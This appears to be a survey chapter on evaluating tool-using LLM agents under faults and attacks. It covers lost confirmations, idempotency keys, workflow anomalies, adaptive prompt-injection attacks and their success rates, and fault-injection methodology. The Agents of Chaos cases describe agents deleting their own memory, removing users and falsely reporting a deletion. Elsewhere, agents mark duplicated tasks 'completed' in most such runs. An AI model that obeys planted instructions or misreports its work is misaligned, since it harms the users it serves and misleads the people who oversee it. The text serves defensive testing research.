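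General-purpose fixes do little for stale data. Mazumder and Lia's weakest agent passed four of the ten stale-data scenarios. It passed three after they added automatic retries, and none of their other fixes raised the score above four. They suggest a specific check for each fault: timestamps for stale data, comparisons between calls for contradictions, and a relevance test for answers to the wrong question. Singh and colleagues would have the tools do part of this work by listing, in machine-readable form, the fields, filters and records they leave out.

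Ordinary code can run most of these checks before a result reaches the model. If a search for Wednesday returns Thursday's flights, the program can withhold them and return an error that describes the mismatch. This makes the silent fault explicit, so the assistant doesn't have to notice it, but the assistant still has to decide whether to retry, reroute or stop. An incorrect check can also introduce a new fault. For example, one that compares the arrival date instead of the departure date would reject every overnight flight.

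## Actions whose outcome the agent never learns

The customer has agreed to the 13:40 flight, and the airline assistant calls the change tool. The booking system moves the passenger, charges $25 and sends a confirmation, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The assistant receives only a timeout error. The fault is explicit because the error shows that something went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the booking changed.

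A timeout in the flight search was simpler because a search changes nothing, so the assistant could just repeat it. In *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a post on the payments company Stripe's blog, Leach lists three points at which a call can fail: while the client is connecting, while the server is doing the work, and after the work is done but before the reply arrives. Retrying is safe in the first case, but the client often can't tell the other two apart. Duffel, a company that lets other businesses book flights, mentions in its notice *We’ve added a new error code* that some requests time out and still leave an order on the airline's systems that Duffel doesn't know about.

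### Retry, assume success or refund

Suppose the change tool charges $25 every time it runs. The assistant has three obvious responses to the timeout.

| Response | If the change went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Call the change tool again | The customer pays $25 twice | The customer gets the right booking |
| Tell the customer that the change is complete | The message is correct | The customer still holds Tuesday's ticket |
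| Restore the Tuesday flight and refund $25 | The customer is back at the start | The airline pays back $25 it never took |

The right response depends on which column applies, but the agent sees the same timeout in both. In a third case, the request is still running and may take effect later. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore counts a retry as justified only if the service guarantees that a repeat is harmless, or if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. An unjustified retry sometimes produces the right booking, so a test that checks only the final booking would pass agents that just got lucky.

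Runs without faults can't expose any of this, because the confirmation always arrives. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on office tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases, over 25,930 runs. No agent duplicated an action in the fault-free runs with the standard setup. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) paired each faulted run with a clean run of the same task. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of the clean runs. When the confirmation went missing, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the tasks they had completed without the fault.

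To test how an agent handles a lost confirmation, an injector has to run the real tool that makes the change and then return a timeout. A second test should return the same timeout without running the tool. Otherwise, an agent that always assumes success will look perfect. In Li's pairs of such tests, the agents' first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs, about as often as in two runs of an identical case (82%), so the agents evidently couldn't tell whether the tool had run.

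### Checking the booking first

An agent can guard against duplicating an action by reading the reservation before it tries again, and strong models usually do this. When Li told agents to perform every action exactly once, six leading models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs with a lost confirmation, compared with 18% for two weaker models.

Ordinary code in the pipeline can cancel out this good judgement by repeating failed calls before the failures reach the model. Automatic retries helped Mazumder and Lia's weakest agent cope with timeouts, but in Li's experiment they lowered, from 72% to 50%, the share of faulted runs in which every action happened exactly once.

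Checking also fails if the original request is still on its way. The reservation looks unchanged, so the agent sends the change again, and both requests go through. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs. They did so in 74% of runs in which the network delivered a request twice, because the agent received a normal confirmation and had no reason to check.

Li proves that an assistant can't solve the problem of the delayed request, however carefully it checks. Suppose an assistant decides when to retry using only what it can observe, and always completes the task within ten minutes if the original request is lost for good. It must then resend the request within those ten minutes. Now suppose the original is instead stuck in a queue for eleven minutes. Until the assistant resends, it sees the same timeout and unchanged reservation as in the first case, so it resends here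 too, and the original goes through afterwards. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because the original could be delayed longer still.

Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking achieved exactly-once results in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited one hour did so in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

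The check itself may return outdated information. Expedia Group warns partners that a new booking may not be retrievable immediately, and advises them to keep trying for 30 minutes before calling support. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, address this with a check that returns true, false or unknown. Their program resends only after "false", and after "unknown" it waits and checks again.

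An unreliable check can be worse than no check. In Li's experiment, the leading models duplicated 28% to 31% of the actions they could look up, compared with 13% of those they couldn't. They trusted the lookup tool when they had one, and usually asked a human operator when they didn't.

### Idempotency, ledgers and reconciliation

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a reservation to Wednesday's 13:40 flight is idempotent, since doing it twice leaves the same reservation. Charging $25 is not idempotent, but a service can make it so with an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to the request. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains the mechanism. If the key is new, the service does the work and stores its response. If the service has already processed a request with that key, it returns the stored response without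 repeating the work. Keys also solve the problem of the delayed request, because the original and the retry carry the same key and only one of them can take effect.

When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was still on its way caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry.

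The way a prompt labels keys can affect which one a model uses when it retries an action. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and listed a second, useless one. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the useless key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". It therefore seems safer to have ordinary code attach the key and keep it the same for every retry.

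A pipeline also needs its own lasting record of the actions it has tried, called an action ledger. Before making a call, the program writes an entry such as "about to move this booking to the 13:40, key 7F3". It marks the entry as complete when the confirmation arrives. If the program crashes in between, it finds the open entry when it restarts.

Reconciliation means checking the target system for the action's outcome and updating the ledger to match. The airline's program would look up key 7F3 in the booking system and find that the change went through, that it didn't, or that its outcome is still unknown.

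### Testing the safeguards separately

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured what these safeguards contribute. The experiment used ten classes of fault, including crashes before and after an action took effect, lost replies, repeated requests and failures to save records. Xu first recorded 96 model responses to 24 invented scenarios, in which an agent adds an alert, updates a support ticket or moves a case to a new status. The trials, 7,513 on Windows and the same number on Linux, replayed these responses without calling a model, so every setup received the same requests. A separate record on the target system's side logged every action that took effect, so Xu could compare what had happened with the pipeline's ledger.

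Xu compared four setups. The full setup had a ledger, keys, reconciliation and tamper-evident records, while the three simpler ones had no protection against repeats. Without faults, all four completed 1,000 of 1,000 operations. Each of the simpler setups carried out an action more than once in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, and the full setup never did.

Xu then removed parts of the full setup. Without reconciliation, the pipeline still never repeated an action, but in all 100 trials with a crash just after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. An assistant in this position would have changed the booking once but would not know what to tell the customer. Without the ledger, the pipeline also never repeated an action, but it recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, while the full setup recovered in all 300.

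Two identical updates to a ticket count as a repeat even though the ticket ends up the same, so the total of 117 repeats doesn't measure harm. In a later set of trials with lost or delayed replies, the simpler setups repeated every alert and every ticket update but none of the status changes. The target system accepted a status change only if the case still had the expected old status, so it rejected the second request. The airline's change tool could get the same protection by refusing any request for a passenger who is no longer on the Tuesday flight.

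The full setup handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one (3.0 compared with 20.6 on Windows, and 42 compared with 319 on Linux). Xu didn't measure how much each safeguard contributed to the slowdown. The typical operation on Windows took about 0.09 seconds longer. A customer chatting with a language model would hardly notice that delay, but it would matter in a system that processes thousands of actions a minute. The full setup also didn't mark an action as complete without saved evidence. When Xu deliberately prevented evidence from being saved, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

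Windows and Linux gave identical counts in all 44 planned comparisons, but this adds little evidence because both ran the same code on the same inputs. Xu also built the target system, which honours keys correctly, so the zero repeats show that the design works with a service that does this. Sah and colleagues sent keys with every change and found that two commercial models recovered from 33% of lost confirmations when only some of the simulated services checked the keys, and from 97% when all of them did.

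### Eight ways for a workflow to go wrong

A workflow can also fail when the agent receives confirmation of every action. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, and the total is €100 over budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer loses €900.

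This is one of eight anomalies in their catalogue. The first three are the possible mistakes after a lost confirmation.

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One action takes effect twice | A retry pays an invoice a second time |
| Missing effect | The workflow finishes without something it needed | An order completes although the payment never went through |
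| Orphaned compensation | The agent reverses an action without knowing whether it happened | A refund for a payment that may not exist |
| Residue | An abandoned workflow leaves something behind | The non-refundable flight |
| Premature effect | An action takes effect before the workflow has settled | An offer letter goes out, and then the manager rejects the hire |
| Contaminated speculation | Finished work relies on something that the agent later withdraws | Invitations name a meeting room whose reservation has since lapsed |
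| Conflicting effects | Two independent runs change the same thing in an uncontrolled order | Two coding agents publish incompatible versions of a file |
| Phantom compensation | An outsider has already acted on something the agent takes back | A supplier starts work on an offer that the buyer then withdraws |

The catalogue leaves out plain planning errors, such as booking a trip to the wrong city. The over-budget trip is nearly a planning error, since an agent that had both prices in advance could have added them up. Trofimov and Novikov argue that this precaution depends on the tools. The agent needs a price quote that doesn't commit it to buying, or a temporary hold that expires by itself. If it can learn the price only by buying the ticket, even a careful agent will discover too late that the trip is over budget.

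### Information the interface doesn't supply

Trofimov and Novikov identify four guarantees that no agent can give if all it can do is call the tools and read the replies:

- **A settled outcome after a lost confirmation.** If a tool offers no keys, no status lookup and no other lasting proof of what happened, then retrying, assuming success, refunding and abandoning the task can each be wrong. Waiting avoids a wrong choice but leaves the task unfinished.
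- **All or nothing across several tools.** If a flight and a hotel are both non-refundable, the program may crash after buying one and before buying the other. Preventing this takes a preparation step in both booking systems, so that neither purchase becomes final without the other.
- **Repair after a conflict.** When two agents make clashing changes that nobody can undo, something outside both agents has to put the changes in order beforehand.
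- **Control over outsiders.** Withdrawing an offer doesn't undo what a supplier has done in response to it.

They present these limits as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs for later, although Li's proof covers a version of the first.

Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on 4,838 servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026 to see how much information real tools supply. MCP lets a developer label a tool with four optional hints: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. About 74% of the tools had at least one hint, but one publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in all four hints on each. Among the remaining tools, 53% had at least one hint.

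Even a complete set of hints would not rule out any of the eight anomalies. The hint about repetition doesn't supply a key, and no hint covers looking up an outcome, undoing an action or holding one back. A newer, experimental MCP feature gives the agent a reference number for checking on a long-running task, but the reply that carries the number can get lost. Developers can add keys and status lookups to their own tools, and some of the surveyed tools may have them. The survey covered only the labels, without calling any of the tools, and left out servers that run on a user's own machine.

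More capable models still help with some of these faults. In a statistical breakdown of what explained the duplicates, Li attributes 53% to the choice of model when an immediate check could reveal the outcome. When it couldn't, the choice of model accounted for 8% and the tool's interface features for 81%.

A capable agent can also ask a person when it can't tell whether an action succeeded. In one of Li's runs, GPT-6 Astra asked a human operator after a timeout instead of posting an announcement again, and the announcement appeared once. GPT-6 Astra duplicated the action in 25% of runs with a delayed request, compared with 46% to 84% for the other eight models. Few agents were as open about their doubts, and in 90% of the runs in which an agent had duplicated an action, its final report gave the task's status as "completed".

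## Accidental faults and deliberate attacks

A dropped connection affects whichever call is under way, so a tester can imitate accidental faults by picking at random from the faults that normally occur. An attacker looks for an input that makes the agent fail and, if one attempt doesn't work, tries another. An agent that scores well under random faults may therefore still fail often under attack.

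### Why random tests miss rare inputs

Suppose each flight in the search results comes with a short remark, and ten of the million possible remarks always make the airline assistant do something harmful. A randomly chosen remark therefore causes harm one time in 100,000. A tester who tries 300 random remarks has about a 0.3% chance of hitting any of the ten. If the tester sees no failures, the rule of three gives a failure rate below about 1%. That bound is correct for random remarks, but an attacker who knows one of the ten succeeds every time.

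An attacker who doesn't know which ten or so of the million remarks work can learn from each failed attempt. Random guessing would take about 100,000 attempts on average. If every failed attempt ruled out half of the remaining remarks, about 17 attempts would narrow the million down to about ten. Real feedback is rarely that informative, but less informative feedback can still make the search practical.

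An attacker also needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds, which is pass@k applied to attacks. The weighted sum for the failure rate in use doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker can make a rare condition as common as they like.

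In *ARB4WM* (2026), some agents that control simulated machines still performed well under random noise but failed quickly when an algorithm optimised the noise to make them fail.

### One field, two kinds of bad content

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in data that an agent reads, such as the result of a tool call. It can work because the model receives the customer's request and the tool's result as parts of the same text and has no dependable way to tell instructions from information. The remarks field in the flight search could contain either an accidental fault or a deliberate attack.

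| | Accidentally wrong value | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the field | The terminal for a different flight | Text telling the assistant to send the booking details to an outside address |
| Who selected it | Nobody; a bug mixed up two records | Someone who can write to the field |
| What happens if it does no harm | The bug carries on as before | The attacker may rewrite the text |
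| Failure | The customer goes to the wrong terminal | The assistant sends the details, even if the rebooking is perfect |

Tests for accidental faults and tests for deliberate attacks define failure differently, so the same run can pass one and fail the other. For example, an assistant that ignores the injected text but books the wrong day has resisted the attack without completing the customer's task. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports how often the attack succeeds separately from how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an injection.

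Researchers also disagree about how much an attack must achieve to count as successful. The public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generally required the agent both to take a harmful action and to give no sign of it in its final reply. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) counts any specified tool call unrelated to the user's request, even a harmless one. Kurakin and colleagues argue that a model may avoid a harmful action only because it recognises the harm, and that a harmless target tests whether the model follows planted instructions at all.

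A model that can detect an attack may still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on classifying web pages as attacked or clean, and separately on carrying out tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the classification test. As with silent faults, detection also produces false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models at the classification, flagged about one in seven clean pages.

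### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack test uses prewritten texts that aren't tailored to the agent, while an adaptive test revises the text in response to what the agent does. Chen and colleagues compared the two on 1,024 browsing tasks with seven agents. They started with existing injections, most of them found on real websites. If the original text failed, one language model examined the run to work out why, and others rewrote the injection. The researchers restored the sandbox before each attempt and automatically checked the agent's answer and the sandbox's final state to determine whether the attack had achieved its goal. The search stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts.

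The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns split the adaptive results into attacks meant to change the agent's answer and attacks meant to change something in the application, such as a file or a message.

| Agent's model | Original text | Adaptive | Adaptive, answer | Adaptive, application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
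| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

The fixed test ranked the agents incorrectly. It made Kimi K2 look safer than Claude Sonnet 5, but the adaptive attack succeeded against Kimi K2 on three times as many tasks.

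Part of the increase comes from having more attempts, since the original text got one try and the adaptive attack got up to 64. At Kimi K2's starting rate of 0.6%, repeating the original text 64 times would succeed on at most about 32% of tasks, so rewriting must account for much of its 95%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which started at 4%, the same calculation gives a maximum of 93%. Its increase could in principle be due to repetition alone, and only a control that repeated the original text 64 times could show whether it was. Defenders have to worry about the total either way, because a real attacker can both repeat and rewrite.

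Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ten defences against prompt injection. Their attacker rewrote each injection over only six rounds and was told only how many user requests it had hijacked. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, but let through 28% of adaptive attacks. Defences that track where a value came from and restrict what the agent may do with it held up much better, because rewording an injection doesn't change its origin.

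A defence can also get credit for the model's own resistance. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases, so any defence added to that model would have looked excellent.

An attack's success also depends on how specific the customer's request is. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43% of cases when the user spelled out the action and its details, and in 88% when the user left the choice of action to outside content. For example, "Move me to the 13:40" is a safer request than "do whatever the airline's notice recommends".

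In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported with attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

### What a failed attack is worth

Although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a training method to defend against injection. Its adaptive attack program scored zero against most combinations of model and defence, so it had no signal from which to improve. The paper does not treat these scores as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

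Some recent results are encouraging. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, that result would be compatible with an attack success rate of up to 2.3%, and a new attacker could use attacks unlike those tested.

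An attack's success rate also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the earlier Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successes against every model kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could read the preceding conversation and knew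 exactly which action to aim for. That claim seems too strong, since a more skilled attacker with the same information could have done better.

Results from Kurakin and colleagues support this doubt. By autumn 2026, some recent models were failing on fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from that competition. Kurakin and colleagues then built an attacker from a swarm of agents that share notes and their best attempts. It could reliably trick models that had seemed robust, and every model they tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. A score from an adaptive test therefore applies to a particular attacker and number of attempts, and may go out of date even if the agent never changes.

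### Agents of Chaos

These benchmarks set the task and the attacker's goal in advance. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, instead let people try whatever they liked on agents that were already running. In February 2026, they gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting files and a command line. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers made ordinary requests and tried to break the agents. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong, including these:

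- A researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its own email setup, with the researcher's approval, and reported success. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.
- An agent refused to give out a social security number, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email.
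- A researcher took on the display name of an agent's owner. The agent noticed this in the original chat channel but not in a new private one, where it deleted the files that held its memory and settings.
- A researcher persuaded an agent to keep a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. Instructions added later led the agent to remove people from the chat server and to try to get other agents to shut down.

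Some failures happened without an attacker. For example, one agent's replies on politically sensitive subjects repeatedly broke off with "unknown error", apparently because of its model provider.

In five other cases, the agents resisted manipulation. They refused to pass on instructions hidden in encoded text or an image, forge the sender of an email, or edit stored emails directly. One agent warned another about a researcher's suspicious requests. Two agents also rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, though they checked the claim by messaging their owner on an account the impostor had supposedly taken over.

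Shapira and colleagues said they aimed to establish that serious weaknesses exist under realistic conditions, "not to statistically estimate failure rates". One counterexample is enough to show that. Open exploration is also good at finding problems that no benchmark designer thought of. For example, one agent noticed an impostor in one channel but obeyed the same person in another.

The study can't provide a failure rate because it has no count of comparable attempts. The researchers changed their approach during the study and didn't record every failed attempt. They also chose which cases to pursue and report, so eleven failures in sixteen described cases is not a failure rate of 69%. For the same reason, the cases in which the agents didn't fail are weak evidence of reliability. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and a few more attempts might have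 changed the outcome of the other cases. A developer could turn the impersonation into a controlled test and measure the failure rate for that one attack by repeating it 50 times in new channels and 50 times in old ones.

### One harness, separate scores

An injector that can return a wrong departure time can also return a planted instruction, so a team can test for accidental faults and deliberate attacks with the same sandbox, traces and baseline runs. *MA-Mesh* (2026) tests how teams of agents handle unreliable tools and malicious agents in separate scenarios. AgentCheck includes security faults alongside timeouts and stale data.

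Besides being convenient, testing faults and attacks together can show when a protection against one makes the other worse. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard and another filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by between a quarter and a half, because they also removed harmless content that the agents needed, in effect injecting a missing-result fault. The reverse can also happen. One successful attack in Nasr and colleagues' study resembled an access error with a list of steps to complete first, and an agent that readily follows the advice in error messages would probably be more exposed to it. Separate tests can also miss combined effects. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which tests several families of perturbation, found that performance under a mixture of two can't be inferred from performance under the harder one.

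Averaging the results for random faults and deliberate attacks can hide important differences between agents. Suppose one agent passes 95% of runs with random faults and 35% of runs with attacks, while another passes 65% of each. Both average 65%, but the first is the better choice for a closed internal system and the second for one that reads text from strangers. The average also depends on how many attacks the tester included and how hard the attacker tried. Some tests measure neither everyday faults nor an attacker who adapts to the agent. *AgentNoiseBench*, for example, uses harmful noise that stays fixed.

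Tests for random faults and deliberate attacks can still share a harness, but this objection is a reason to report their results separately. The failure rate under random faults should be reported with the mix of faults, and the success rate of attacks with the attacker's model, information and number of attempts.

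## What an injected failure is evidence of

Suppose a tester makes the airline's change tool report success without saving anything, and the assistant tells the customer that the new booking is in place. It seems natural to conclude that the assistant handles false confirmations badly and will mislead real customers. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The fault took effect: the tool reported success while the booking stayed on Tuesday.
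2. The agent met the fault: the false report reached the model, and the model had occasion to use it.
3. The outcome differs from what would have happened anyway.
4. The agent could have done better, because it had some way to find out that the report was false.
5. The fault resembles one that occurs in use.

If one of the first four fails, the run provides little evidence of how the agent handles the fault. If only the last fails, the weakness is real but may never affect a customer.

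### Whether the fault reached the agent

A log entry for each injected fault shows whether the fault took effect, but the results don't always include that information. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared two ways of injecting faults into OpenStack, a cloud platform. Its "no failure" category includes both faults that never activated and faults that activated without any visible effect. Many faults in that category could mean either that the software is robust or that the faults never activated.

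The same confusion can make an agent look robust. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one value in the agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, and found no effect on two older models. This doesn't show that either model resists wrong values, because Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely called a tool and most of GPT-4o mini's calls were invalid.

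### Four faults with known contradicting evidence

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first four premises by injecting four types of fault into the airline and retail tasks of *τ-bench*, with 30 cases of each type. The last column of the table shows how often the agent treated the false information as true on its first attempt at each case, excluding a few control cases.

| Fault | What the agent receives | What contradicts it | Runs that relied on it |
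|---|---|---|---|
| Return date | A reservation with the return flight moved to an earlier date | The outbound flight in the same result, since nobody returns before leaving | 149 of 149 |
| Payment source | The wrong category for a payment method | The payment method's identifier in the same result, if the agent knows what it stands for | 89 of 150 |
| Item option | The wrong option for an item in a shop order | The shop's product record, once the agent knows which variant the customer ordered | 47 of 58 |
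| False confirmation | A report that a flight change succeeded, although the system saved nothing | The unchanged reservation, if the agent reads it again | 101 of 141 |

He and colleagues tested two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. A model faced a fault only in tasks it had already solved without one. Three of the models repeated each case up to three times, for a total of 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault took effect in 1,189 of them.

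To make sure the agent could have done better, He and colleagues accepted a case only after finding at least one way to expose the fault in time. Starting from the faulty result, and using only its normal tools and the information it had, the agent had to be able to see the contradiction before using the false value. This requirement excludes undetectable faults such as the stale timetable.

### When the agent saw the evidence

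An agent may not have seen evidence that was available to it. In the false-confirmation cases, one agent might tell the customer that the flight has changed before it reads the reservation. Another might read the reservation first, see the old flight, and still tell the customer that it has changed. Both runs contain the same false statement, so they look the same in a count of failures.

For each run, He and colleagues therefore recorded when all the contradicting evidence was in the text the model works from, and when the agent first used the affected fact in a message or a tool call. Correct uses count too, so the time of first use doesn't depend on whether the agent made a mistake. Reading the reservation just to check it does not count.

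Of the 101 runs that relied on the false confirmation, 44 eventually saw the unchanged reservation. Only 17 of those saw it before first using the false report, and the other 27 saw it afterwards. Adding up the counts for the five models gives the full picture:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 |
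| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

In 84 of the 101 runs, the agent had no contradicting evidence when it first used the report, so the 72% total doesn't measure how often agents ignore such evidence. Those 84 agents could have checked the reservation and didn't. That is still a shortcoming, but it has a different remedy, because ordinary code can read the reservation after every change and give the result to the model.

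That remedy might not work equally well for every model. GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 29 of the 57 runs in which the agent saw the evidence in time, and it relied on the false report in only one of them. The other four models relied on it in 16 of their 28 runs. In all 57 runs the agent chose to look at the evidence, and an agent might pay less attention to a reservation it hadn't asked for.

The order of events also affects what counts as recovery. In 27 runs the agent saw the evidence late, and in 26 of those it had stopped endorsing the false report by the end. It still endorsed the report at the end of 14 of the 17 runs in which it saw the evidence early but relied on the report anyway. A check of only the final message would pass most of the late runs, even though the customer had already heard that the flight had changed.

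The return-date results are the clearest case of agents missing evidence in front of them, because all 149 runs used the wrong return date even though the outbound date was in the same result. For faults that require a second lookup, somebody has to work out from the traces when the agent first relied on the false information, and automated tools are not yet good at this. Of the tools that He and colleagues scored on all four types of fault, the best found the exact step in only 51% of cases.

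### What would have happened anyway

Gurram paired each faulted run with a clean run, in which the same model did the same task without the fault. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, agents gave a wrong answer in 74.5% of the faulted runs and 52.4% of the clean ones. The injected value therefore accounts for about 22 percentage points of the faulted runs' error rate, but a tester without the clean runs would have blamed it for the full 74.5%.

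The estimate also depends on how the tester grades the answers. Gurram used a program that recomputed the correct result. A panel of language models graded the same pairs and found a difference of only 2.5 points, because its reference answers merely described the task.

*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) makes a closer comparison by continuing the same run twice from the same tool call, once with the true result and once with a false one. This removes differences that arise before the fault, but the two continuations can still differ by chance.

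*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that chance variation can be. To imitate memory errors, the researchers flipped two bits in one of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) before each faulted run. They used 218 tasks, with 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulted runs of each, or 6,814 runs in total.

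On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that call tools, the share of tasks completed changed as follows:

| Model | Clean runs | Faulted runs | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56.0% | 52.3% | −3.7 |
| Granite4.1-30B | 32.0% | 28.4% | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.0% | 57.0% | +6.0 |

Qwen3.8's rise is more likely to be ordinary variation than a benefit of random memory errors, in which case the two smaller falls could be ordinary variation too. A tester who had tried only Qwen3.6 would have seen a small loss and had no reason to doubt that the faults caused it. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from the variation between runs.

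Testers need many clean runs because an agent can fail a task by chance, even without an injected fault. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, with or without a fault. If a tester compares one clean run with one faulted run, the clean run will succeed and the faulted run will fail a quarter of the time by chance alone. Even with ten clean runs and twenty faulted ones, the standard error on the difference for that task is about 19 percentage points. Testers can detect small effects only across many tasks, and only if they repeat the clean runs as well as the faulted ones.

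Some effects were much clearer. The models produced 38% more text on average in the faulted runs, and almost all of the extra text came from runs in which the model repeated a single token (a word or part of a word) until it reached its output limit. Rubey and colleagues also took one fault that had led an agent to obey a planted instruction and repeated it across all the AgentDojo samples. The success rate of such attacks rose from 31% to 43%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. This shows that a single memory error can make a model more likely to obey planted instructions with little effect on its ordinary work. It doesn't show what a typical error does, because they picked this fault for the harm it had already done.

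He and colleagues required one clean success before injecting a fault, but this does not replace repeated clean runs. They largely avoid the problem of ordinary variation because they count only the cases where the agent relied on the injected false confirmation, not all task failures. An agent could hardly make that particular error in a run without the injection.

### Whether the fault resembles a real one

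*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, gives realism two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether the condition could occur in practice and one for how faithfully the test reproduces it. A timeout is plausible, for example, but an injector that returns the error instantly reproduces it poorly.

Neither score measures how often the condition occurs. That frequency matters for estimating how many customers a weakness will affect, but not for showing that the weakness exists.

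Many fault mixes are invented. Gupta, for example, gives each type of fault its own injection probability and sets these to add up to roughly the chosen fault rate. Better sources exist for the types of fault. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) sorts 833 reports from 473 code repositories into 73 specific types. Together, the 55 developers who answered a survey had met faults from every subcategory, and no further class emerged. A tester can take plausible faults from this list, but it doesn't give their rates in operation, and neither do the bug reports behind MCP-Injector's mix.

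Another option is to reuse real incidents. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose broken data pipelines, supplements its injected faults with public code changes that fixed a real problem. It includes a change only if the problem appears in the old version and disappears in the new one.

For many agent failures, no such collection exists. *CatchBench*, which tests methods for locating the faulty step in a run, plants its faults because labelled real examples of the kind it needs don't exist at scale (*CatchBench* (2026)). It requires that a simple detector looking for traces of the injection be unable to tell faulted runs from clean ones, because otherwise a method could score well by recognising those traces. It also requires people to confirm that a sample of the planted faults look like real ones, and reports that it has not met this requirement.

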